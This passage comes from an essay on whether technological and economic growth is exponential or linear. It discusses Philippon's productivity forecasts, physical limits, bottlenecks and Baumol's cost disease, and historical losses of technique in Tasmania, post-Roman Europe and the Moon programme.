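To test the idea, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to American data from 1947 to 1983 and used each to forecast productivity up to 2019. Both fitted the earlier years equally well, but the straight line forecast the later ones much better. He then made repeated ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating the trend each year. The linear model was more accurate in every country, and the exponential model's errors were typically 30% to 60% larger. In Taiwan, where productivity rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, the exponential model predicted far too much growth.

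Output per hour can still curve upward, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment per worker. In Philippon's model, output per hour eventually rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. With his value of 0.3, the exponent is 1.43:

| Years | Total factor productivity | Its growth rate | Output per hour | Output per hour added in the last 40 years |
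|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 1 | |
| 40 | 2 | 1.25% | 2.69 | 1.69 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.83% | 4.80 | 2.11 |
| 120 | 4 | 0.63% | 7.25 | 2.44 |

For output per hour, this path has B = α − 1, or −0.7. Living standards rise by more in each generation than in the one before, although the growth rate falls towards zero. With a constant population, American output doubles between 2020 and 2060 in the exponential model and rises by 59% in the linear model.

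An early discovery is also worth much more in the exponential model than in the linear one. Philippon considers what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s, which he links to electrification, had come 20 years sooner. In the exponential model, everything invented since would have built on the higher level, and American output would now be twice as large. In the linear model, it would be about 15% larger, which he finds more believable. He argues that a better microscope can lead to better medicines, but that this produces exponential growth only if the medicines help people build better microscopes.

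### How far the straight line can be trusted

Productivity follows a straight line only until a break changes its slope. In Philippon's account, growth in Britain began between 1650 and 1700, and its increments became larger around 1830. In the United States, the yearly increment more than tripled around 1930. He links these breaks to new technologies that affect the whole economy. He also suggests that there is a 0.5% to 1% chance of such a break in any year, and that the new increment depends on the level already reached. Over several centuries, these breaks make growth curve upward, much as Hanson's separate eras do. The linear forecast therefore holds only until the next break, which may not be obvious when it comes. Philippon estimates that a forecaster in 1830 would not have noticed the change until about 1850.

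The evidence for the years before 1890 is also much weaker. Philippon has no direct measure of British productivity for those years, so he derives one from income per person by assuming that hours worked and capital's share of income stayed constant. He calls these assumptions "heroic" and notes that people probably started working longer hours.

Even the modern result depends on what productivity includes. Productivity rises linearly when it includes gains from education, but without them, the increments in one of his American series shrink over time. If the twentieth century's expansion of education cannot happen again, future increments may be smaller.

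His forecasting test compares only linear growth (B = −1) and exponential growth (B = 0). The linear model forecasts better, but this does not show that growth is exactly linear, since a value of B in between might do better still. Groth and his colleagues let B vary when they fitted postwar output per head, and found values both above and below −1.

Research productivity also falls when growth is measured Philippon's way. On his figures, American total factor productivity has grown in equal steps since the early 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, so each unit of effort now adds about one twenty-third as much. Changing the definition of an idea reverses the result for chips, but not for the economy as a whole. Philippon says that additive growth does not necessarily solve this puzzle. Guzey and colleagues would reply that total factor productivity is a poor measure of innovation.

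### Past the peak growth rate

World output may be growing at a pace between linear and exponential. Philosopher Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) makes this case, arguing that the world's economic growth rate may have peaked around 1965. By the essay's figures, world output in 1965 was $9.1 trillion in 1990 dollars and grew by 5.9%, adding about $0.5 trillion. In 2012 it was $72 trillion and grew by 3.5%, which adds about $2.5 trillion, though the essay's table gives $2.1 trillion, which does not match its own growth rate. Over three doublings of output, the growth rate fell by two-fifths while the amount added each year grew about fivefold. The growth rate therefore changed roughly in proportion to output raised to the power −0.25 (B = −0.25).

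The decline was less regular than it looks from those two years. In the same table, output doubled in the 13 years to 1965, and the next three doublings took 15, 17 and 15 years. Roodman's figure of 19 years for the doubling up to 2019 fits a slowdown better. Population explains part of the slowdown. The world's population growth rate has halved since 1968, which took about one percentage point off the growth of total output.

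Vinding also sketches a future in which growth rates fall as they once rose, reaching 1.8% in 2037 and 1% in 2082. Yearly increases would then level off at just under $3 trillion, so growth would go from nearly exponential to linear. The data don't require the fall to mirror the rise, and Vinding does not claim it will. He concludes only that nobody should be more than about 90% sure that growth rates will exceed their past peak.

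In a later essay, *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding adds that many machines are already close to their maximum efficiency. Electric motors turn about 90% of the energy they use into motion, so no future motor can be twice as efficient. This rules out repeating some past gains but does not limit how many motors people build or how much electricity they generate.

### Physical limits

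Growth could continue at today's rates for a very long time by human standards, but not forever. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay quotes Robin Hanson's calculation that if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would be about 10^60 times as large after 3,000 years. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms and the world has roughly ten billion people, so each atom would have to support as much economic output as the average person does today. Karnofsky makes a similar argument in *This Can't Go On*, where growth of 2% a year multiplies the economy by 10^70 in a little over 8,100 years, less time than has passed since farming began.

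These sums do not prove exactly where growth must stop, because output measures value, not matter, and a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. But to keep growing for long after that point, an economy would have to get more value out of each atom than the whole world produces now, which is hard to imagine.

Energy gives a nearer limit. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, solar panels would have to cover all the Earth's land in less than 350 years. In 1,350 years, people would need all the energy the Sun gives off. Fusion power would not help for long, since by then the reactors would have to produce more power than the Sun. However, the economy can grow faster than energy use. According to Crawford, energy use per person flattened around 1970 after a couple of centuries of exponential growth. American output per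 person has kept growing since.

Computing also has physical limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that if performance doubled every two years, a one-kilogram computer would reach the ultimate physical limit in about 250 years, after improving by 40 orders of magnitude. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that no civilisation could keep doubling its total computing at this rate for more than 600 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light. Both figures are upper bounds, and particular technologies reach their limits much sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay notes that silicon transistors were close to theirs in 2017.

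At present rates, growth will not reach any of these ultimate limits this century. An economy that grows by 2% a year from 2026 will be just over four times as large in 2100. Energy use growing by 2.3% a year will be about five times as large, whereas Murphy's limit for panels on land allows roughly a 3,000-fold increase. A century of doubling every two years would use only 15 of Lloyd's 40 orders of magnitude. If growth slows before 2100, the cause will have to be a nearer constraint, such as a shortage of researchers.

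If output grew much faster, at 30% a year, and energy use kept pace, demand would reach Murphy's limit for land in about 31 years. Growth could continue at that rate for longer only if people found energy beyond the Earth's land or produced far more with each unit of energy.

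## Uneven progress and the limits set by the slowest parts

An economy's growth rate is an average over thousands of technologies, some of which double in performance every year or two while others take a generation. The average can rise or fall even if every technology improves at a constant rate, because it depends on how the technologies combine.

### Lienhard's fourteen technologies

The mechanical engineer Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, compared how fast 14 technologies improved. He chose qualities that inventors had strong reasons to improve, so he included the depth of wells but not the height of buildings. He worked out how many times better each technology became in 30 years, roughly an inventor's working life. The table shows eight of them, and the last column converts his figures into yearly growth.

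| Technology | Measure | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land transport | speed | 1803–1965 | × 1.86 | 2.1% |
| Mechanical clocks | accuracy | 1400–1920 | × 1.95 | 2.2% |
| Steam power | share of the fuel's energy turned into work | 1742–1850 | × 2.5 | 3.1% |
| Electric bulbs | light per watt | 1880–1960 | × 6.4 | 6.4% |
| Air transport | speed | 1884–1967 | × 10.1 | 8.0% |
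| Refrigeration | coldness | 1860–1936 | × 21.5 | 10.8% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | height reached | 1926–1957 | × 807 | 25% |
| Computers | bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | × 10^12 | about 150% |

Technologies that began before the 1830s roughly doubled in quality over a working life. Among those that began later, the time needed for a given improvement halved for every 25 years later a technology started. But each technology kept its own rate of improvement once it was established. Land vehicles, for example, continued to get about 2% faster each year even after aircraft had overtaken them.

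On these figures, each technology grew exponentially (B = 0), and the acceleration came entirely from new technologies that improved faster than the old ones. Hanson's account of economic history has the same structure. Lienhard suggests that people get used to a certain rate of improvement in a device and don't demand more. He links the break in the 1830s to the rise of organised research.

Lienhard says his data show "unequivocally" that advances in technology have sped up further advances since the 1830s, which is too strong a conclusion from 14 cases. Only four of those technologies began before then. The newest are mostly electronic, and he measured them over a few decades near their start, whereas the figure for clocks covers five centuries. A new technology that improves slowly is also unlikely to make such a list. If his trend had continued, a technology that began in 2026 would double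 in quality about every six weeks.

The rates also depend on the unit. The energy of a moving vehicle rises with the square of its speed, so land transport improved by about 2% a year in speed but about 4% a year in energy. Lienhard's table is good evidence that rates differ enormously, but small differences in it mean little.

### Costs and patents

Cost per unit is easier to compare across technologies, although it misses changes in quality. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected inflation-adjusted costs for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used every suitable series they could find, each covering 10 to 39 years. Costs fell roughly exponentially for beer as well as for transistors, but the fit ranged from very good to rather poor.

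They also tested several formulas by using the early part of each series to forecast the rest. A general version of Moore's law assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, while Wright's law assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the two were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially.

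The difference would matter if production slowed. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%. If that total doubles every five years, costs fall by 4.4% a year, but if it doubles every ten years, they fall by only 2.2%. Steady improvement in a technology may therefore depend on a growing market, just as steady progress in chips has depended on a growing number of researchers.

The best source for the range of rates is *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which uses much of the same data to estimate the yearly change in cost for 66 technologies. Costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 44% for hard disks, 39% for transistors, 10% for solar panels and 2% for American milk, but rose by about 14% a year for nuclear electricity. Coal shows no long-term trend. After inflation, it cost about as much in the early 2010s as in 1890.

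For 13 of the 66 technologies, the data showed no clear improvement. Costs fell by 30% a year or more for only five of the other 53, all in electronics or DNA sequencing. For nearly all the rest, costs fell by about 12% a year or less. The faster a technology's costs fell, the more the change varied from year to year. If costs fell by about 10% a year on average, the change in a single year typically differed from that by around 10 percentage points.

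Both studies cover only technologies with recorded costs. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to cover nearly everything in the American patent system. They sorted 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 fields. They had direct measurements of performance for 30 technologies, and those that improved quickly tended to have patents at the centre of the citation network, linked to many earlier and later inventions. They used this relationship to estimate an improvement rate for every field.

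The estimated rates of improvement run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. The mean is 19%, but a few very fast fields pull it up, and more than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 of the 1,757 fields improve faster than computer chips, which improve by an estimated 36.5% a year. Those 201 include 106 of the 174 fields in computing and communications. Electric motors improve by 8.8% a year and drilling for oil and gas by 6.5%.

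These rates are estimates rather than measurements, and the highest are the least reliable. Researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, so the rates for software are based on a pattern found mostly in other technologies. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the published version of the study gives a range of 2% to 216%, with a different field at the top. The lower part of the range is more believable because it agrees with the cost data. Computing is an outlier in both the estimates and the cost data, so a forecaster who treats it as typical will expect far too much from most other technologies.

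### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Even a fast technology eventually approaches a limit. The simplest equation for an S-curve is

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

where *K* is the limit and *r* is the growth rate at the start. The growth rate at any later time is r·(1 − y/K), so it is close to *r* while the level is low, half of *r* when the level is halfway to the limit, and a tenth of *r* at 90% of the limit. The increments keep getting larger until the halfway point and then shrink. People who have seen only the first half of an S-curve have therefore seen ever larger steps, as they would on an exponential.

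A series of S-curves can produce steady long-run growth if a new technology with a higher limit takes over each time an old one levels off. Suppose each successor raises the limit tenfold and a new one matures every ten years. Performance then rises unevenly, but it grows by an average of 26% a year. If successors mature only every 20 years, the average drops to 12%. If no more successors arrive, growth stops at the last technology's limit. The exponential trend lasts only as long as inventors keep finding successors at regular intervals, which the S-curve doesn't guarantee.

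Kurzweil uses this idea to argue that computing will keep growing exponentially for at least another century. His chart of 49 machines covers five technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

The chart shows that computing kept improving through four changes of technology, but not that each old technology had reached its limit first. A better method can replace one that is still improving. The doublings also came faster as the century went on. Successive S-curves can explain this only if new technologies arrived at shorter intervals or brought larger gains.

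Progress in integrated circuits looks less smooth up close. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) recorded the highest number of transistors per square millimetre each year from 1959 to 2013, using chips from Intel and its predecessor Fairchild. In each of the six waves they found, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

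They also fitted two periods of plain exponential growth to the same data. In the first, density doubled every 17 months (63% growth a year), but from 1973 it doubled only every 33 months (29%). Growth in density therefore slowed within Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. Kurzweil measured speed per dollar, which can grow at a different rate because chips can also get faster or cheaper.

Six waves fit the data better than two exponentials, even after a statistical penalty for the more complicated model. But the waves may be due to chance, since a quantity that fluctuates randomly around an exponential trend also has bursts and flat stretches. Singh and colleagues argue that S-curves found over short periods usually disappear over longer ones, and they cite a study of the optical equipment used to print chips, in which an apparent limit did not last. Whether or not the waves are real, a few flat years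 are poor evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to run out of room to shrink by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to succeed them as the sixth paradigm of computing. He had predicted that such chips would be common by 2009, and later claimed that they were. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* replied in 2010 that they were still a niche product. Stacked memory chips have since become common, so he may have been early. Even so, a forecast that depends on a successor technology can be off by many years if that technology is late.

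### Technologies that found no successor

Outside computing, the record is mixed. Clocks fit Kurzweil's pattern well, since the electrical and atomic clocks that replaced mechanical ones after the 1920s were far more accurate. Refrigeration fits too. A magnetic method took over in 1933 and soon reached much lower temperatures than methods based on liquefied gases.

A trend can resume after a gap longer than anyone's lifetime. In 1783, the first year of manned flight, a balloon reached 9,000 feet, but Lienhard writes that fliers could not go much higher for the next century and a half, until they had breathing equipment.

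The efficiency of steam engines could not keep growing exponentially, because no engine can put out more energy than it takes in. In the eighteenth century, steam engines turned about 0.6% of their fuel's energy into work, and this share grew 2.5-fold every 30 years. At that rate, it would have passed 100% around 1911. Progress instead slowed after about 1850, and the best plants around 1900 reached 25 to 27%. Other ways of producing power can cost less or pollute less, but they are subject to the same limit.

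Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster well before physics required it. The top speeds in Lienhard's data rose from about 40 miles an hour in 1905 to 2,070 in 1965. Another 30 years at the same rate would have brought them to about 21,000, faster than a satellite in low orbit. But most airliners still fly about as fast as the jets of the 1960s. Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003, and no successor has entered service. Lienhard wrote in 1979 that there was little reason to make aircraft faster, because starting, stopping and turning now determined how long a journey took.

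Part of the contrast between aircraft and computers comes from how we measure their progress. Calculations per dollar is a broad measure, so any machine that calculates can continue the trend. Aircraft speed is a narrow measure that leaves out the gains in cost and safety that continued after speed levelled off. Still, passengers who wanted faster Atlantic crossings did not get them. Kurzweil's rule describes twentieth-century computing well, but these cases give little reason to treat it as a law of technology.

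### Sudden jumps

Sometimes a new technology is so much better than its predecessor that progress jumps ahead of the earlier trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in nearly 40 trends, including the size of ships, the height of structures and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress.

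Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new kind of superconductor in 1987. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one large jump. The researchers had picked trends where they expected large jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower.

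Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. At 1% growth a year, a century of progress multiplies the level by 2.7, which one good invention might achieve. At 35% a year, roughly the rate for computer chips, the same century multiplies it by about ten trillion. The lack of a hundred-year jump in a fast-moving field is therefore weak evidence about whether large advances can happen there.

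### How the slowest part limits the whole

If a product needs several parts, rapid progress in one of them can do surprisingly little for the total. Suppose two workers make a product that needs one part of each of two kinds. In an hour, a worker can make either x₁ parts of the first kind or x₂ of the second. Each product then takes 1/x₁ + 1/x₂ hours of work, and the two workers supply two hours of work every hour. Their hourly output is therefore

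Y = 2/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂)

With both x₁ and x₂ at 1, output is 1. If x₁ rises to 10, output rises to 1.82, and if x₁ rises to 100, output rises to 1.98. However large x₁ becomes, output never more than doubles. Even this gain requires the first worker to help make the second part. If the first worker makes only the first part, output stays at 1, because the second worker still makes only one part an hour. Economists call the slow part a *bottleneck*.

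Usually the slow part improves too. The next table assumes that x₁ grows by 20% a year and x₂ by 2%.

| Year | Growth of the simple average of x₁ and x₂ | Growth of output when both parts are needed | Share of work spent on the slow part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 10.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 17.0% | 4.6% | 84% |
| 20 | 19.3% | 2.6% | 96% |
| 30 | 19.9% | 2.1% | 99% |

Both technologies improve at constant rates, but the growth rate of their simple average rises towards 20% while the growth rate of output falls towards 2%. As the fast technology pulls ahead, it counts for more in the simple average but less in output, because it has hardly any work left to save. An index that adds up technological achievements can therefore show acceleration in an economy whose output growth is slowing.

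### Baumol's cost disease

The last column of the table shows the pattern that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. His best-known example is a string quartet, which takes as many players and as much time to perform today as when the composer wrote it. Factory workers produce more every year and earn higher wages. Musicians' pay must rise too, or too few people would become musicians. Each concert therefore costs more relative to factory goods, even though the musicians are no less productive. If factory productivity and wages both grow by 2% a year, the relative price of a concert doubles in about 35 years.

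This "cost disease" doesn't make people poorer. If factory productivity doubles, an hour's wages buy twice as many factory goods as before and the same amount of music. But if people keep consuming the two in fixed proportions, a growing share of workers and spending goes to the slow sector, and the economy's growth rate falls towards that sector's rate.

Fast-improving goods can also contribute less to growth as they get cheaper, because their share of spending falls. Gordon estimates that electronics and communications account for about 7% of American spending. If productivity in that sector rises by 20% a year, it adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth. If falling prices halve the sector's share of spending, the same rate of improvement adds only 0.7 points.

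### When the limit weakens

The limit is tight only when people cannot easily replace the slow good with the fast one. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If one good becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people buy about σ% more of it relative to the other. The two-part product has σ = 0, because it always needs one part of each kind. If workers can move freely between the two goods, the formula for any other value except 1 is

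Y = [(x₁^(σ−1) + x₂^(σ−1))/2]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, output is the square root of x₁·x₂. The table shows how output changes when x₁ improves a hundredfold and x₂ stays at 1.

| σ | Output when x₁ = 100 | Highest possible output | Share of spending on the slow good when x₁ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 72% |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 50.5 | no limit | 1% |

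Baumol's result holds only when σ is below 1. Above 1, people switch to the fast good, and the slow one gradually drops out of their spending. Just below 1, a limit exists but is so high that an economy might not come near it for generations. Arguments about bottlenecks, including those about how much AI can raise growth, therefore depend heavily on σ, which is hard to estimate for goods and methods that don't exist yet.

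The limit also depends on how much of the work is slow to begin with. If the slow part makes up a tenth of the work instead of half, and σ is 0, output can rise tenfold before it reaches the limit.

New inventions can change σ. A quartet takes as long to play as it did before recording, but one recorded performance can reach millions of listeners, many of whom accept it in place of a concert. The old limit remains for listeners who still want live performances.

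Inventors also have a strong reason to work on a bottleneck. When the slow part takes up half the work, making it 1% more productive raises output by about 0.5%. At 99% of the work, the same improvement raises output by almost 1%. But extra effort may not be enough to speed it up. Singh and colleagues found very little relationship between the number of patents in a field, a rough sign of research effort, and how fast the field improved. Some parts may be slow because the problem is hard, in which case the whole keeps growing at close to the pace of those parts even after most researchers have turned to them.

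## How techniques are lost and progress reverses

Technology sometimes regresses, but the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) doesn't allow for this. Because *s* and *y* are both positive, the level of technology in the equation never falls. In reality, a technique that nobody writes down survives only while people practise and teach it, and learners copy it imperfectly. A society keeps the technique if enough people learn it for a few of them to match or beat their teachers.

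The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into a model. In each generation, N people try to learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, by copying the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α (alpha), which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Learners also differ from one another, and β (beta) measures how widely. Through luck or experiment, a few become better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of those. In each generation, average skill changes by

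−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The best of N learners is on average β·ln N better than the average learner, so copying the best gives the next generation a head start of that size. Against this, a typical copy loses α. The remaining 0.577β arises because lucky learners exceed the typical result by more than unlucky ones fall short of it, which pulls the average copy slightly above the typical one.

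Skill holds steady when ln N equals α/β − 0.577, where N is the number of learners. If α/β is 7, that happens at about 616 learners, and any smaller group gradually loses the skill.

| α/β (difficulty of the skill) | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A shrinking population therefore loses its hardest skills first and can keep improving the easy ones. Suppose β is 1 and the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000. A skill with an α of 8 goes from gaining 0.87 per generation to losing 0.52, while one with an α of 5 still improves, but more slowly.

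In Henrich's model, doubling the number of learners always adds the same amount, about 0.69β, to the change in each generation. In Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. Extra people therefore contribute much less in Henrich's model than in Kremer's once a society is safely above the threshold.

### Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, one of the isolated regions that Kremer had compared. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimated that there were 800 to 1,000 learners for each skill, leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different skills. That is enough to keep a skill with an α/β of 7 but too few for one with an α/β of 8. These thresholds are only illustrations,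 since he had no measurements of α or β for any real skill.

By the time Europeans described it, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape, a site on the Tasmanian coast, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool among those dating from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool among those from 4,000 years ago. They found no bone tools from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had vanished from sites across the island by 3,800 years ago. Over the same period, stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model would predict for an easier skill.

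Henrich argued that a harsh climate could not explain the difference, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived even further south, ate similar food, and had bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn clothes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison is helpful, but it is only one case. Henrich also accepts that the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, and that the early fish bones may have come from seals' stomachs.

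### Objections and replies

Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, objected that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their tasks. He thinks people usually give up skills because they change their tools or their way of getting food, and rarely because they have too few experts to copy. He also doubted that every learner on the island could find and copy the best person.

Henrich (2006) replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* that this assumption works against his critic's conclusion. If skill declines even when everyone copies the best person, it should decline faster when they copy someone worse. He added that ideas did travel around the island. Hunting with dogs spread across it rapidly, and people along the western and northern coasts used a fine stone from a single quarry.

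The reply only partly succeeds. Copying the best person makes decline less likely, but it is also the reason population size matters. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues simulated people who learned only from a parent and found no link between population size and skill. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

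Henrich had already considered the case where a share *p* of learners copy the most skilled person and the rest copy their parents. This multiplies the change in skill by *p* and leaves the threshold at 616. But the threshold stays the same only because, in his equation, children copy their parents with no average loss of skill. If they copied parents as imperfectly as they copy experts, a society would need more learners to keep the same skill.

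Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the Tasmanian evidence. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. If so, the islanders gave up an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

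*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, defends the model but leaves discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper. It cites evidence that foragers learn first from their parents and later from more successful people, as when Aka children in central Africa go on to learn from great hunters.

The wider evidence is mixed. Of the eight studies that Vaesen and colleagues consider adequate tests, two found that larger populations had more complex tools and six did not. Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies counted only the people in each group, while the model concerns everyone who shares knowledge, including neighbouring groups. This is a fair point, but it makes the model harder to refute, because there is no record of who learned from whom. The link looks stronger among farmers and herders. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution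 in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, across 40 such societies, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had people make paper planes. Flight distances improved over the generations only when each learner saw one earlier plane, not two or four. The larger groups did offer better planes to copy, so learners may have had too much to take in.

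Henrich's model shows how an isolated population could lose a skill without any disaster or change in people's abilities. Tasmania is a weak example, though, because the only loss both sides of the debate accept is of a tool that may have been easy to make.

### The Roman economy

Europe lost techniques on a larger scale after the western Roman Empire collapsed. Roman builders had a mortar that hardened under water. *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* (Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav, 2008) reports that builders lost the method for making it in the early Middle Ages and did not recover it until the early thirteenth century. Builders north of the Alps stopped using fired brick in about the fifth century and took it up again only in the twelfth. When Florence held a competition in 1418 to design its cathedral's dome, the dome of the Pantheon in Rome, less than two feet narrower,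 had stood for almost 1,300 years, but architects no longer knew how the Romans had built it.

Nobody recorded the total output of the Roman economy, so historians estimate its rise and fall from physical remains such as shipwrecks. A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue of ancient Mediterranean wrecks lists more than a thousand, with a peak in the first centuries BCE and CE and a long decline afterwards. The decline suggests that seaborne trade shrank, but it probably exaggerates how much. Divers usually find a wreck by its cargo of clay jars, which last for millennia. When merchants switched to wooden barrels, their ships became harder to find. Wrecks could also have become rarer because ships grew larger or safer.

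Lead pollution in Greenland's ice avoids these problems, because wind carried smoke there from European smelters regardless of how many ships sank. Aiyar and colleagues use a 1994 ice record by Hong and colleagues, in which pollution falls sharply after the collapse of the western empire and rises again when Europe's population starts to recover. In a much more detailed record published in 2018, McConnell and colleagues found that emissions plunged during plagues in the second and third centuries, long before the western empire ended, and stayed low for more than 500 years.

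The lead came largely from smelting ore for silver, much of it in Spain, so it is a better measure of mining and coinage than of farming, which employed most people. Pollution would also have fallen if a government put less silver in its coins or a mine ran out. Neither lead nor shipwrecks show whether people had forgotten how to do something or were doing less of it, so the evidence for lost knowledge comes from the cement, the brick and the domes.

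Aiyar and colleagues also report that the number of major inventions per decade in Europe fell and recovered along with its population. But the count comes from a 1908 German handbook, and many early inventions probably went unrecorded. Even if the count is accurate, a fall in new inventions means slower progress, which is different from losing existing techniques.

### When a technique stops paying

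In Aiyar and colleagues' model, people abandon a technique because it becomes unprofitable, even if experts can still teach it. Each specialised product has a fixed cost, so its makers need enough customers to cover it. If a plague or drought reduces the population, the market shrinks and some makers stop production. The model assumes that people pass on only the techniques they use, so any technique that goes unused for a generation disappears. Afterwards, the population can recover only as far as the remaining techniques allow, until people rediscover the lost ones.

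Roman brickmakers supplied large building projects with standard materials, which helped builders finish the enormous Baths of Caracalla in five years. Once few people could pay for such buildings, making bricks on that scale was no longer worthwhile.

The size of the loss depends on how strongly output responds to labour. With a plausible exponent of one-third in the production equation, halving the population cuts the number of profitable techniques by 16%. Once the shock ends, the population recovers to about 90% of its old level within four or five generations. If people then rediscover or replace 1% of their techniques each generation, full recovery takes about 17 generations, or more than 400 years.

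On these numbers, one temporary shock can delay a full recovery for centuries, but it cannot keep the population near half its old level for long. Europe's population fell to about half its Roman level and did not fully recover until after the year 1000. That probably required repeated shocks, or a lasting one such as the end of safe trade across the empire.

### Supersonic airliners and Moon landings

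Modern societies can stop using a technique without forgetting it. Airliners stopped getting faster in part because supersonic flight was unprofitable. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and only British Airways and Air France flew it in regular service. In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise, which closed many possible routes. But engineers still knew how to build supersonic aircraft. Air forces continued to fly them, and the American company Boom flew a civilian test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025.

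Crewed flight to the Moon stopped after Apollo 17 in December 1972, when the American government no longer wanted to pay for it. Recovering the ability has taken much longer than losing it. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026) reports that Artemis II flew a crew around the Moon in April 2026, but that a landing still depends on new landers and spacesuits. NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 to build a lander for 2024. The planned landers require transferring very cold fuel between spacecraft in orbit, which nobody had done as of May 2026.

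NASA (2026) confirmed on 23 October that Artemis III will only practise docking with test landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and that Artemis IV is to land people on the Moon in 2028. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that outside experts doubt the date and that China aims to land astronauts by 2030.

Political demand for Moon landings fell first, and some practical knowledge was lost as well. MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year Ahead of Planned 2028 Moon Landing* (2026) quotes Lori Glaze, who runs NASA's exploration programme, as saying the agency was "trying to bring back that capability". NASA's Artemis manager, Jeremy Parsons, described the agency as "rebuilding our core competencies" after relying on outside suppliers. Its own engineers recently redesigned, built and tested a critical fuel-line part in five months, for about a tenth of the cost a supplier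 had estimated. The delay in returning to the Moon also has other causes, since the new landers work differently from Apollo's and Congress at first provided too little money for the two that NASA wanted.

### Reactors and buildings

A technology can become more expensive even as builders gain practice. France built its 58 pressurised-water reactors under unusually favourable conditions, with central planning, standard designs and stable regulation. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Arnulf Grubler (2010) found that the inflation-adjusted cost per unit of capacity still more than tripled between the first reactors and the last. The number of reactors doubled nearly six times, so costs rose by about 20% with each doubling, when under Wright's law they should have fallen.

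Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque later used figures from France's national audit office and found a smaller increase in costs. They also found that builders learned when they repeated a reactor of the same size and type, but that each move to a larger design raised costs again. The failure was therefore mainly institutional, because the industry kept replacing designs it had learned to build. The French had not forgotten how to build reactors, and demand held up for most of the programme.

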